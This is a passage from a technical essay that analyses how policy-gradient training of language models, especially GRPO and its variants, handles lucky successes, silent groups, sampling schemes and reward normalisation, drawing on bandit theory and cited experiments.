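A run's *regret* is the total reward it gives up compared with always taking the best action. If regret grows logarithmically with the number of steps, the policy soon makes very few mistakes, whereas linear growth means it keeps losing reward at the same rate.

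*Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) shows a sharp threshold in the learning rate η for problems with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1. If η is slightly below the gap Δ between the actions' mean rewards, average regret grows logarithmically with the number of steps on every such problem. If η is slightly above Δ, average regret on some problems grows as a power of the number of steps. The exponent is about 1 − Δ/η, so it is 0.5 when the learning rate is twice the gap and 0.8 when it is five times the gap.

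The threshold agrees with the calculation for the curved probability. Baudry and colleagues give each action its own logit and move the two in opposite directions, so the difference between them changes twice as fast as a single logit would. A learning rate of Δ in their setting therefore corresponds to 2Δ in the example, for rewards with variance of about 1. Their proof requires the odds of choosing the worse action to fall on average at every step, and the example violates this requirement.

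Below the threshold, the guarantee is strong enough to be useful in a finite run. With a gap of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula limits average regret over 20,000 steps to about 81, compared with 1,000 for choosing at random.

They also simulated 10,000 runs at each of several learning rates. A win earned a reward of 1 and a loss earned −1. The better action won 55% of the time and the worse one 50%, so their expected rewards differed by 0.1. The table gives the percentage of runs that had done worse than random choice by each point in training.

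| Learning rate | After 5,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

At the highest learning rate, nearly one run in six is worse than random after 20,000 unbiased updates. In a similar experiment with ten actions, the final losses formed one cluster of successful runs and one of failures, with few runs in between. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw a comparable all-or-nothing pattern in small language models. A developer who trains one model gets one draw from such a distribution and can infer little about that model from the average over many runs.

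Nobody can set the learning rate by this rule in practice, because it depends on a gap that is unknown before training. The gap also varies between choices within a task, so the same rate can be safe for some and too high for others. Luck most affects choices between nearly equal actions. Getting one of these wrong reduces reward only slightly, though it could matter more outside training.

The limits on the learning rate become stricter with more actions. In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jia and Ouyang (2026) study a continuous-time version with steady noise. They prove that regret is logarithmic if the learning rate is below 2Δ/(Ks), where K is the number of actions and s is the reward variance. If the gaps or variances differ, the strictest comparison with the best action sets the limit. For two actions, this matches the threshold from the example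 once both logits are accounted for. The guarantee weakens rapidly as actions are added, because the regret bound contains a term that grows exponentially with K.

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, shows that luck can do serious harm when there are many actions. His problem is also in continuous time. The second-best action is worse than the best by a small gap Δ, all the others are worse by 1, and only the top two have noisy rewards. He proves that regret grows in proportion to the number of steps unless the learning rate is of the order of Δ² or smaller. With a gap of 0.002, Δ² is 500 times smaller than Δ. The proof assumes that the number of actions is at least of the order of log(n/Δ), where n is the number of steps, and that the learning rate is at most a small constant divided by the number of actions.

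Policy gradient "picks a winner" between the two good actions at random, in Lattimore's words, because an early lead gained by luck tends to widen. While the bad actions are still common, both good actions earn more than the policy's average reward, so both become more likely. The more common of the two grows faster even if it is slightly worse, as in the earlier example of a policy that was rarely careful. By the time the bad actions have disappeared, one of the good actions has nearly all the probability.

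Afterwards the policy chooses between two actions, but at first it almost never tries the better one. The convergence theorem guarantees that it eventually recovers, but the horizon in Lattimore's result can be very long. His simulations of the ordinary step-by-step algorithm showed the same behaviour with a gap of 0.002. The behaviour did not appear with only three actions, which suggests that it requires more bad alternatives.

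Jia and Ouyang's guarantee allows a learning rate proportional to the gap, but it doesn't contradict this result. With as many actions as Lattimore's problem needs, the exponential term makes their limit on regret larger than the most regret the policy could accumulate in the available steps, so the guarantee holds however badly the policy does.

A sufficiently low learning rate prevents random noise from determining which action the policy settles on. Lattimore (2026) proves this for ordinary discrete steps in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, and gives a safe rate of Δ² / (120 · Δ_max · log(nK)). Here Δ and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps in mean reward between the best action and the others, n is the number of steps, and K is the number of actions. For ten actions, a million steps, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a largest gap of 0.5, that rate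 is about 0.00001. The policy would hardly learn anything at this rate. An action with a probability of 10% and a mean reward 0.3 above the average would gain only about 0.3 in its logit over the whole run, if its probability and advantage stayed the same.

Lattimore thinks the logarithm may be unnecessary, but his continuous-time result suggests that the square of the gap is probably necessary. He also notes that Baudry and colleagues found a small error in an earlier proof by Mei, Zhong and colleagues of logarithmic regret, and that the corrected argument probably gives a slightly weaker result.

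Language models have an enormous number of possible responses, most of them bad, and often several strategies with similar success rates. Training them therefore resembles Lattimore's problem more than a choice between two actions. However, trainers average over many rollouts and start from a pretrained model that already prefers some strategies. The bandit results show that unbiased updates alone don't protect a run from early luck, but not how often real training runs go wrong.

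### Whether experience teaches learners to avoid risk

An older result in learning theory suggests that luck should make learners cautious rather than reckless. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. A learner that drops an option after bad results stops collecting evidence about it, so it never discovers that the results were bad luck. After good luck, the learner keeps using the option and corrects its overestimate as it sees the true average. Risky options produce more bad early results, so learners come to avoid them.

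A simple learner shows the effect in an extreme form. It tries a safe option that always pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. It then keeps picking whichever has the higher average so far, choosing the risky option in a tie. Eventually the risky option's failures outnumber its successes, its average falls below 0.5, and the learner never tries it again. Every run therefore ends with the safe option, although the two are equally good on average. If the risky option paid 1 on 55% of attempts, it would be better than the safe one, but about 82% of runs would still abandon it.

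Policy gradients behave differently when the options are equally good. Suppose the policy starts with a 50% chance of each option and uses a baseline of 0.5. Safe rollouts then have no effect, and risky ones raise or lower the logit by equal amounts with equal probability. The average logit therefore stays at zero, but individual runs drift away from zero. Models trained on random rewards can drift in a similar way, although no behaviour earns more than another.

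When the policy mostly takes the risky option, each update is small, and the logit drifts upwards like half the logarithm of the number of steps. When it mostly takes the safe option, risky rollouts are rare but each causes a large update, and the logit drifts downwards like the full logarithm. Since the average logit across runs must remain zero, two-thirds of runs favour the risky option and one-third the safe one in the limit of very long training, which is the reverse of the hot stove effect. With a baseline of zero, the logit drifts equally fast in both directions, and the runs split evenly in the limit.

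Something like the hot stove effect appears when the risky option is better and the learning rate is too high. Baudry and colleagues proved that regret can grow as a power of the number of steps, using an example where one action gives a reward of 1 or −1, with a small positive average, and the others always give 0. A series of early losses makes the policy nearly stop choosing the noisy action. Rewards of zero cause no updates, so the policy can recover only on the rare steps when it tries that action again. Unlike the simple learner, it does recover eventually, and when the learning rate is below the threshold, these failures add little regret on average.

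The opposite mistake, adopting a bad gamble after early luck, is easier to correct if the baseline is near the average reward. In the first example of this section, suppose luck has raised the risky option's probability from 10% to 90%. The average update to its logit is still −0.0045 per rollout, but the variance is less than an eighth of what it was at 10%. Because the policy now samples the risky option most of the time, nearly every batch includes some of its failures. If the baseline is well below the rewards, the mistake is no longer easier to correct, because sampling even the worse option reinforces it.

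The hot stove effect therefore only partly carries over to policy gradients. Policy gradient training can wrongly move a policy away from a good gamble that it rarely samples, but it does not generally make policies avoid risk.

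## What small groups of rollouts do to rare successes

In practice, a trainer compares each rollout with only 7 or 15 others from the same prompt. On a prompt the model rarely solves, most groups contain no success and produce no update. When a success appears, it dominates the update. So a lucky success has more influence on the step in which it occurs, but the average update is still correct.

### Comparing each rollout with the others

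GRPO's group mean includes the reward of the rollout being scored. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead uses the mean reward of the other rollouts. The trainer samples rollouts independently, so this baseline doesn't depend on the scored rollout. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a short proof that this makes the gradient estimate unbiased.

The two baselines give almost the same update. Write Rᵢ for the reward of one rollout, bᵢ for the mean reward of the other G − 1, and m for the mean of the whole group. The group's rewards add up to Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ. Dividing this sum by G gives m, and subtracting m from Rᵢ gives

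Rᵢ − m = (G − 1)/G × (Rᵢ − bᵢ).

This holds for every rollout, not only on average. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its leave-one-out advantage is 1 and its GRPO advantage, before any further scaling, is 7/8. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) calls the two methods practically equivalent, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, calls the effect of switching between them modest. The ratio of the GRPO advantage to the leave-one-out advantage rises with group size, from 1/2 for two rollouts to 15/16 for sixteen, so a trainer that mixes group sizes gives larger groups somewhat more weight.

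Even in groups of two rollouts, the reinforcement of lucky successes cancels out on average. In the coding-agent example, the reckless logit moves only if one rollout succeeds, the other fails, and they used different actions. A reckless success with a careful failure occurs in 3.8% of groups and raises the logit by 0.25, while a careful success with a reckless failure occurs in 13.4% and lowers it by the same amount. The average change is −0.024, exactly half of the −0.048 that the full gradient gives.

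### Silent groups and lone successes

If all G rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. With binary rewards and a success rate of p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. The first term is the probability that every rollout succeeds, and the second is the probability that every rollout fails.

| Success rate | Silent, G = 8 | Silent, G = 16 | Silent, G = 64 |
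|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time produces silent groups as often as one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied it to the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on about 215,000 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. The rates logged in training runs are even higher. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes a run in which 69% of 800 groups were silent, most of them because every rollout failed. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for a run with groups of eight on a standard mathematics dataset, and the rate rose from 54% early in training to 62% late in training.

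At a 5% success rate and a group size of eight, only about a third of groups produce an update, and 83% of those contain exactly one success. That success gets an advantage of +0.875, while each of the seven failures gets −0.125. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the positive and negative weights in a group always have equal totals, so a lone success carries as much weight as all the failures combined. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the success's weight even larger.

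The update also reinforces whatever was incidental in the successful rollout. Suppose the model skips a final check in 20% of its rollouts, and the check makes no difference on this prompt. If the lone success skips the check, the update raises the logit for skipping it by about 0.088, averaged over the failures that might accompany it. If the success includes the check, the logit falls by about 0.022. The second case is four times as common, so the average change is zero. But a run that solves this prompt only a few times may not produce enough successes for the two to balance. Other prompts in the batch can help average out the error if they share the parameters the habit depends on.

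### Why the surviving groups look biased

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, examine only the groups that produce an update. They compare the advantages in these groups with the exact advantage, which uses the policy's true success rate as the baseline. They prove that on prompts with a success rate below one half, correct answers get too small an advantage on average. On easier prompts, wrong answers get too small a penalty on average.

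We can see the effect by counting rollouts in a thousand groups of eight on a prompt with a 5% success rate.

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 400 | 7,600 |
| Rollouts in silent groups | 0 | 5,307 |
| Rollouts in groups that produce an update | 400 | 2,293 |
| Exact advantage | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| Average advantage in groups that produce an update | +0.831 | −0.145 |
| Total weight with exact advantages | +380 | −380 |
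| Total weight in training | +332.5 | −332.5 |

In the groups that produce an update, successes get less weight than they should and failures get almost three times their proper penalty. However, 70% of failures fall in groups that produce no update, so they get no penalty. Over all thousand groups, the excess penalties offset the missing ones, and the total weight on successes and the total penalty on failures are each seven eighths of their exact values, as follows from the leave-one-out identity.

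The bias therefore appears only if we ignore groups whose rewards are all the same. Yang and colleagues say that the average error over all groups is zero and that their results concern only groups with mixed rewards. Before the division by the standard deviation, GRPO does not systematically under-reward rare successes, though the paper's title could easily suggest that it does.

### What a correction would do to lucky successes

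To compensate for the conditional bias, Yang and colleagues propose reweighting each group's rollouts by comparing the group's success rate with a running average from earlier batches. If the group did worse than average, the method multiplies the weight of its successes by the exponential of the gap and divides the weight of its failures by the same number. If the group did better, the method does the reverse.

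Suppose the running average is 50% and one rollout in eight succeeds. Leaving aside a constant that applies to every rollout, the success's weight rises from 0.875 to 1.27, and each failure's penalty falls from 0.125 to 0.086. The success then has more than twice the combined weight of the seven failures, so if the success was lucky, the failures offset much less of its effect.

Even so, this reweighting doesn't reverse the average update on the prompt. With binary rewards, let w₊ and w₋ be the weights of a success and a failure, averaged over the other rollouts' possible outcomes. A rollout with reward R then has an average weight of w₋ + (w₊ − w₋)R. The constant w₋ drops out like a baseline, so the average update is w₊ − w₋ times the exact gradient. The same argument applies to any rule that sets weights only from the group's rewards and earlier batches. As long as successes get more weight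 than failures on average, such a rule changes the length of a prompt's average update but not its direction.

In this example, the reweighting makes the prompt's average update about 37% larger than under GRPO without the standard deviation. Lucky successes on the prompt still cancel, but more of the cancellation must come from careful successes in other groups. For the group with one success, the new weights are equivalent to scaling the reward up and lowering the baseline from 0.125 to 0.063. Chung and colleagues found that low baselines make a run more likely to commit to whatever it happens to sample, so the correction may make early luck more harmful.

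Yang and colleagues report that, for Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO, it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%, and the gain on one of them came mainly from its harder problems. These results don't show that GRPO's average update was wrong, because giving hard prompts more weight could improve accuracy anyway. They also don't show whether the additional correct answers came from sound reasoning.

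### How small groups lose rare successes

Small groups can lose a good way of acting as well as amplify a bad one. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group produces an update without containing any example of a rare correct approach. If a rollout succeeds with probability p overall and by the rare approach with probability q, the chance is

(1 − q)^G − (p − q)^G − (1 − p)^G.

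The first term is the chance that no rollout succeeds using the rare approach. The other two terms subtract the chances of the groups that give no learning signal, those in which every rollout succeeds in a common way and those in which every rollout fails.

Suppose 2% of a model's rollouts are careful and always succeed, 90% take a shortcut that works one time in five, and the remaining 8% always fail. The overall success rate is 20%. If rollouts are sampled in groups of eight, 17% of the groups produce no update, 68% produce an update but contain no careful rollout, and 15% contain at least one careful rollout.

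In the 68%, only the shortcut has successes to reinforce. The advantages add up to zero, so the careful logit doesn't move, but the shortcut's logit rises whenever the group also contains one of the rollouts that always fail. Care then becomes less probable, because the probabilities must add up to one. Averaged over all groups, the update still raises the careful logit by 0.014 and leaves the shortcut's unchanged, but that whole gain comes from the 15% of groups with a careful rollout. If a run samples few of those groups early on, care may become so rare that the run almost never samples it again.

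Medium-sized groups are most likely to produce an update that misses the rare approach, because smaller groups more often produce no update and larger ones are more likely to contain the approach. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO at five group sizes and measured how often it solved mathematics benchmark problems in one attempt (pass@1) and at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). The second column below gives the chance of missing care in the example, which is not fitted to their data.

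| Group size | Updates that miss care (example) | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 51% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 68% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 70% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Before training, the model's pass@1 was 10.9% and its pass@256 was 70.5%. With groups of eight, training more than tripled pass@1 but lowered pass@256, so the model lost some correct answers it could previously find with many attempts. The pattern fits the theory, although these runs also divided advantages by the standard deviation, which has its own effects.

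The remedy in *F-GRPO* is to multiply all of a group's advantages by a power of the group's failure rate, usually the square root. A group with seven successes in eight then keeps about 35% of its weight, and a group with one success keeps about 94%. With groups of eight, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%. But lowering the learning rate instead, to match the average reduction in weight, raised it to 69.2%, so most of the gain seems to come from taking smaller steps. This fits the bandit results, where lower learning rates made runs less likely to settle on the wrong action.

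### Replacing silent groups with new prompts

Trainers have two main ways to avoid wasting computation on silent groups, and these affect lucky successes differently. They can draw other prompts or keep sampling the same one.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a popular extension of GRPO, takes the first approach, called dynamic sampling. The trainer samples a fixed number of answers for each prompt, discards groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. In the paper's experiments, adding this step raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

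With binary rewards and no division by the standard deviation, discarding silent groups multiplies the average update by the same number for every prompt, so lucky successes cancel exactly as before. Silent groups add nothing to the total, so removing them only reduces the number of groups over which the trainer averages. If 44% of groups are silent, the average update becomes about 1.8 times as large, which has the same effect as drawing 1.8 times as many prompts and raising the learning rate in proportion.

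*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye et al., 2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty, because hard ones rarely survive the filter. The filter does reduce the number of groups from hard prompts in a batch, but not the average effect of those groups. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, only a third of groups survive, and the average update from a surviving group is three times the average over all groups.

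*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that dynamic sampling penalizes failures on hard prompts too heavily. It calculates that with a 10% success rate and groups of eight, the filter multiplies the average penalty for a failure by 1.92 and leaves the average reward for a success almost unchanged. This is the same conditional effect as in the table of a thousand groups. The filter removes failures that had no penalty, so the average penalty is higher among the failures that remain, but the total penalty is the same.

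Their remedy doubles the weight of successes in groups where fewer than half the rollouts succeed. Average accuracy was about 5% higher than with the best of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. As with the reweighting by Yang and colleagues, the average direction on each prompt stays the same with binary rewards, but a lone lucky success gets twice the weight and the failures in its group get no extra weight.

Apart from dividing by the standard deviation, DAPO's full recipe departs from the neutral case only by adding a penalty for very long answers to the reward. *DAPO* defines the filter by correctness alone, so the filter discards eight correct answers even if their lengths give them different rewards. This loses an update that would have discouraged excessive length.

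### Sampling the same prompt until it succeeds

The second approach gives hard prompts more attempts. In *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025), the trainer samples in stages and resamples only the prompts that have no correct response yet, up to a limit. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, the chance of finding no success is 66% after one stage of eight rollouts and 19% after four stages.

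Xiong and colleagues explain why this kind of sampling can change the objective. If the trainer samples until the first success, a prompt with success rate p needs 1/p rollouts on average. If every rollout counts equally, the prompt's weight is proportional to 1/p. This corresponds to maximizing the average logarithm of the success rate, so an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%.

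The version they trained favours hard prompts in a different way. It collects a variable number of rollouts, then picks a small group for the update, with equal numbers of successes and failures where possible. The baseline is the success rate among all the rollouts collected. At a 10% success rate, choosing equal numbers makes the average update about 4.6 times as long as it would be with an ordinary sample. The paper's formula also divides by the success rate, which multiplies the update by another ten, but its step-by-step listing of the algorithm omits this division. With or without it, rare successes on hard prompts gain much more weight than under dynamic sampling.

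The average update on any single prompt still points in the right direction, but the relative weight of the prompts changes, which matters for a habit the model applies to all of them. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and on these careful attempts succeed 90% of the time and gambles 50%. On the hard half, careful attempts succeed 2% of the time and gambles 10%. Gambling is worse overall, succeeding 30% of the time compared with 46%. If one logit controls the habit everywhere and the model gambles in 20% of rollouts, the ordinary average update lowers that logit by 0.026, but weighting each prompt by 1/p, where p is the model's success rate on that prompt, raises it by 0.139.

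The second update is the correct gradient for the logarithmic objective, so it involves no sampling error. But successful gambles on hard prompts now outweigh failed gambles on easy ones, and the model learns a habit that lowers its overall success rate. The cancellation fails because the objective is no longer the average reward.

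## Dividing by the standard deviation when rewards are right or wrong

Adaptive sampling can teach a model to gamble by giving hard prompts more weight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives them more weight, though much less than weighting by 1/p does. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average update on any single prompt still points in the direction that raises its success rate fastest, so the reinforcement of lucky successes on that prompt cancels out as before.

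### How much a lone success weighs

If k of the G rollouts in a group succeed, the group's rewards have mean k/G and standard deviation √(k(G − k))/G. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives every success an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and every failure an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). For a group of eight, the advantages are as follows.

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total weight of successes |
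|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

A lone success therefore has a weight of 2.65 in a group of eight and 3.87 in a group of sixteen. A lone failure has a weight of the same size, so the division amplifies rare failures as much as rare successes.

Although a lone success has a large weight, its group moves the model less than an evenly split group does. Bay and Yearick prove that a group's total update equals its standard deviation times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of its successes and its failures. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. For a group of eight with one success, the division raises the multiplier from 44% to 66% of its value for an evenly split group, which increases a lucky lone success's relative influence by about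 half. This adds to the noise problems described earlier, but it doesn't bias the average.

### Why lucky successes still cancel on each prompt

The proof looks at one rollout and holds the other G − 1 fixed. Suppose s of the others succeeded. If this rollout succeeds too, the group has s + 1 successes, and the rollout's advantage is

b = √((G − s − 1)/(s + 1)).

If it fails, the group has s successes, and its advantage is

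a = −√(s/(G − s)).

The trainer samples rollouts independently, so s doesn't depend on what this rollout does. As in the reweighting proposed by Yang and colleagues, a then drops out like a baseline, leaving an average update of (b − a)∇p, where p is the prompt's success rate.

The number b is never negative, a is never positive, and they are never both zero, so b − a is always positive. Averaging over the possible values of s gives

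average update = w(p) ∇p,

where w(p) is the average of b − a when each of the other rollouts succeeds with probability p. This weight is positive for every group size. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove the same result for any rule that sets a rollout's weight from its own binary reward and the number of other successes.

In the coding-agent example, the overall success rate is 54%, and w(p) is 1.86 for groups of eight, so the average update to the reckless logit is 1.86 × −0.048 = −0.089. GRPO discourages recklessness, as the plain policy gradient does, and dividing by the standard deviation only makes the step longer.

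Random rewards don't affect the proof, provided each reward is still 0 or 1 and the randomness is independent between rollouts. If a checker reverses each verdict with probability ε, it marks rollouts as successes at a rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The gradient of that rate is 1 − 2ε times the true gradient, so it points in the right direction as long as the checker is wrong less than half the time.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested this kind of noise by training a one-billion-parameter language model on grade-school mathematics. Training with 10% of the checker's verdicts reversed produced 91% of the usual accuracy gain in one run and 106% in another. Rewarding correct formatting alone produced only 30% and 16% of the gain, because that reward has a different gradient.

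Dividing by the standard deviation does not exactly undo the 1 − 2ε shrinkage, although Hou explains the small loss in accuracy by arguing that it does. It would if noise changed every reward in a group by the same linear formula, but flipping individual verdicts also changes the spread. On a prompt with a 20% success rate, and with very large groups, 10% flips shrink GRPO's average update to 73% of its normal length, compared with 80% without the division. Adam can offset a shrinkage that affects all prompts alike, which may be why the loss was small.

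### More weight for very hard and very easy prompts

As the group grows, w(p) approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), one divided by the true standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. This limit is the slope of 2·arcsin(√p), so with very large groups GRPO maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts, whereas the plain policy gradient maximizes the average of p. Davis and Recht derive this objective, and so do Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

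Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to even out noise. A success rate estimated from a fixed number of attempts is noisier near 50% than near 0% or 100%, but the transformation makes the noise about equal everywhere. The drawback is that a given improvement in success rate counts for more near the extremes. The next table shows w(p) relative to its value at 50%.

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 64 | Very large groups |
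|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 1.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 5% or 95% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 10% or 90% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Small groups limit the effect because, on a prompt the model almost always or almost never solves, most groups have identical rewards and contribute no gradient. As p approaches zero, w(p) approaches √(G − 1), the weight of the only success in a group. With groups of eight, even the hardest prompt gets only 43% more weight than one with a 50% success rate.

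The reweighting can still favour a habit that lowers average success. Suppose half of a model's tasks are hard and half are of medium difficulty. A habit of trying wild shortcuts raises success on hard tasks from 1% to 2% and lowers it on medium tasks from 50% to 48%, so average success falls from 25.5% to 25%. To check whether GRPO favours the habit, we can integrate w(p) over each change in success rate, which gives the change in GRPO's objective on that kind of task.

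| Training rule | Gain on hard tasks | Loss on medium tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain success rate | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| GRPO, G = 64 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.083 | 0.040 |

At the conventional group sizes of 8 and 16, the loss is larger than the gain, so GRPO discourages the disposition, though only slightly at 16. At 64, the gain is larger and GRPO encourages it. Sampling more rollouts per prompt, the usual way to reduce noise, therefore also shifts the average update further towards extreme prompts.

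Because w(p) is symmetric, raising success from 98% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, so the tilt does not specifically favour gambling. It would equally encourage a habit of careful checking that slightly raised success on easy tasks but lowered it by two percentage points on medium ones.

GRPO also favors hard prompts less strongly than weighting by 1/p does. In the earlier example, weighting by 1/p gives the hard prompts about 23 times the weight of the easy ones, which is enough to encourage gambling. GRPO with very large groups gives them only about twice the weight, so it still discourages gambling.

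Success on one prompt trades off against success on another only if the same tendency affects both. A model that could tell hard tasks from medium ones would learn to use shortcuts only on the hard ones, and average success would rise. Davis and Recht note that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum under any increasing function of p, because it can solve every prompt. They see no reason to prefer any such function to p itself, and say the practical effects with many prompts are hard to guess.

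Bay and Yearick estimated how much the division shifts the training signal on real problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B mentioned earlier. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The division also helped the simulated model learn hard problems. After 150 steps, the mean success rate on the quarter of problems that started out hardest was 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated problem had its own logit, so learning one could not interfere with another, and the simulation could not show the harm to medium tasks.

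The extra weight near 100% may also make training less stable. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, analyse training on a single prompt and find that safe steps must shrink in proportion to the failure rate as the model approaches perfect success. GRPO's steps shrink only with the square root of the failure rate. If failures fall from 4% to 1%, a safe step shrinks to a quarter of its size, but GRPO's step only halves. Suk and Duan hypothesise that this is why training sometimes stalls below 100%.

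### The "spurious advantage" of guesses

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO's formula teaches models to guess because it gives a lone success so much weight. In a group of sixteen rollouts, a correct guess that is the only success gets an advantage of 3.87, whereas each success gets 1 when half the group succeeds. They call the part of this weight that comes from guessing the *spurious advantage*, and they expect it to be large wherever guesses often succeed. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random would get four of sixteen rollouts right on average.

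They also looked for guessable problems in MATH, a standard training set of competition problems with free-form answers. About 56% of the 7,399 problems they could parse have answers from a limited range. Nearly a quarter have a whole number between −10 and 10 as the answer, which a random guess in that range would match 4.76% of the time. Another 23% have a whole number between −100 and 100, which a random guess would match 0.5% of the time. Even a guesser who knew what kind of answer to give would be right about 1.5% of the time, averaged over all the problems.

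A model that always answered "2" would get 2.69% of the problems right. Picking at random among the ten most common answers would get about 2.1% right. The paper gives 20.6% for this, but that must be the share of problems whose answer is one of those ten, because picking at random among fixed answers can't score higher than always giving the best one.

The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every success an advantage of 1, even if it is the only success in its group. If k of the G samples succeed, each failure gets −k/(G − k), so that successes and failures have equal total weight. The paper concludes that this keeps the spurious advantage out of the update.

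The neutrality proof applies to SignBalance as well, and it contradicts that conclusion. For this rule, b − a equals G/(G − s), and averaging it gives

w(p) = 1 + p + p² + … + p^(G − 1).

This is positive, so SignBalance's average update on a prompt points in the same direction as GRPO's and the plain policy gradient's. If a guess succeeds 25% of the time and a derivation 60%, all three rules favor the derivation over the guess, and their average updates differ only in size.

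SignBalance shifts weight towards easy prompts. With groups of sixteen, a prompt with a 90% success rate gets about eight times the weight of one with a 1% success rate. In the example with hard and medium tasks, the disposition's gain is 0.010 and its loss is 0.039, so SignBalance discourages it more strongly than the plain success rate does. SignBalance could therefore reduce gambling that helps mainly on hard prompts, but for a different reason from the one the paper gives.

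Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with SignBalance and with other methods. The table gives some of the resulting scores, in percent. SAT-Math and AQuA are multiple-choice tests, and MATH-500 has free-form answers.

| Method | SAT-Math | AQuA | MATH-500 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.62 | 29.53 | 56.60 | 34.24 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.75 | 25.98 | 55.60 | 34.23 |
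| DAPO | 71.88 | 36.22 | 55.40 | 36.27 |
| SignBalance | 71.88 | 35.43 | 53.60 | 36.61 |

The gains on multiple-choice tests fit the paper's account but are weak evidence for it. Every SAT-Math score in the paper is a multiple of 1/64, so if the test has 64 questions, the 6.26-point gap between GRPO and SignBalance is four questions. The paper reports each run's best checkpoint, chosen by the average over these same tests. During the last 30 checkpoints of the GRPO run, scores on three multiple-choice tests typically varied by 2.69 points. SignBalance stayed ahead of GRPO through most of training, so a single lucky checkpoint can't explain the gap, but the whole run could have been lucky.

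DAPO did as well as SignBalance on SAT-Math and slightly better on AQuA, although it keeps the division blamed in the paper. Removing the division without favouring easy prompts also made little difference. Dr. GRPO, leave-one-out REINFORCE and two simplified versions of SignBalance all give prompts equal weight on average, apart from effects of response length. Their averages ranged from 34.23 to 35.09, and GRPO's average was at the bottom of that range.

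The explanation also fits the training data poorly. MATH answers are mostly numbers and expressions, so the model had few chances during training to earn rewards by guessing letters. In the paper's two sample transcripts, the GRPO model works out the right answer and then chooses the wrong letter, which looks more like a problem with the answer format than a learned habit of guessing.

SignBalance also had the best average with a 3-billion-parameter model, at 43.78 compared with 42.80 for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter search agent, it averaged 37.80, compared with 36.44 for the best of six existing methods. These results suggest that SignBalance may be useful, but they don't show that GRPO's average update rewards guessing, because neither experiment measured how often the models guessed.

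### Small differences between variants

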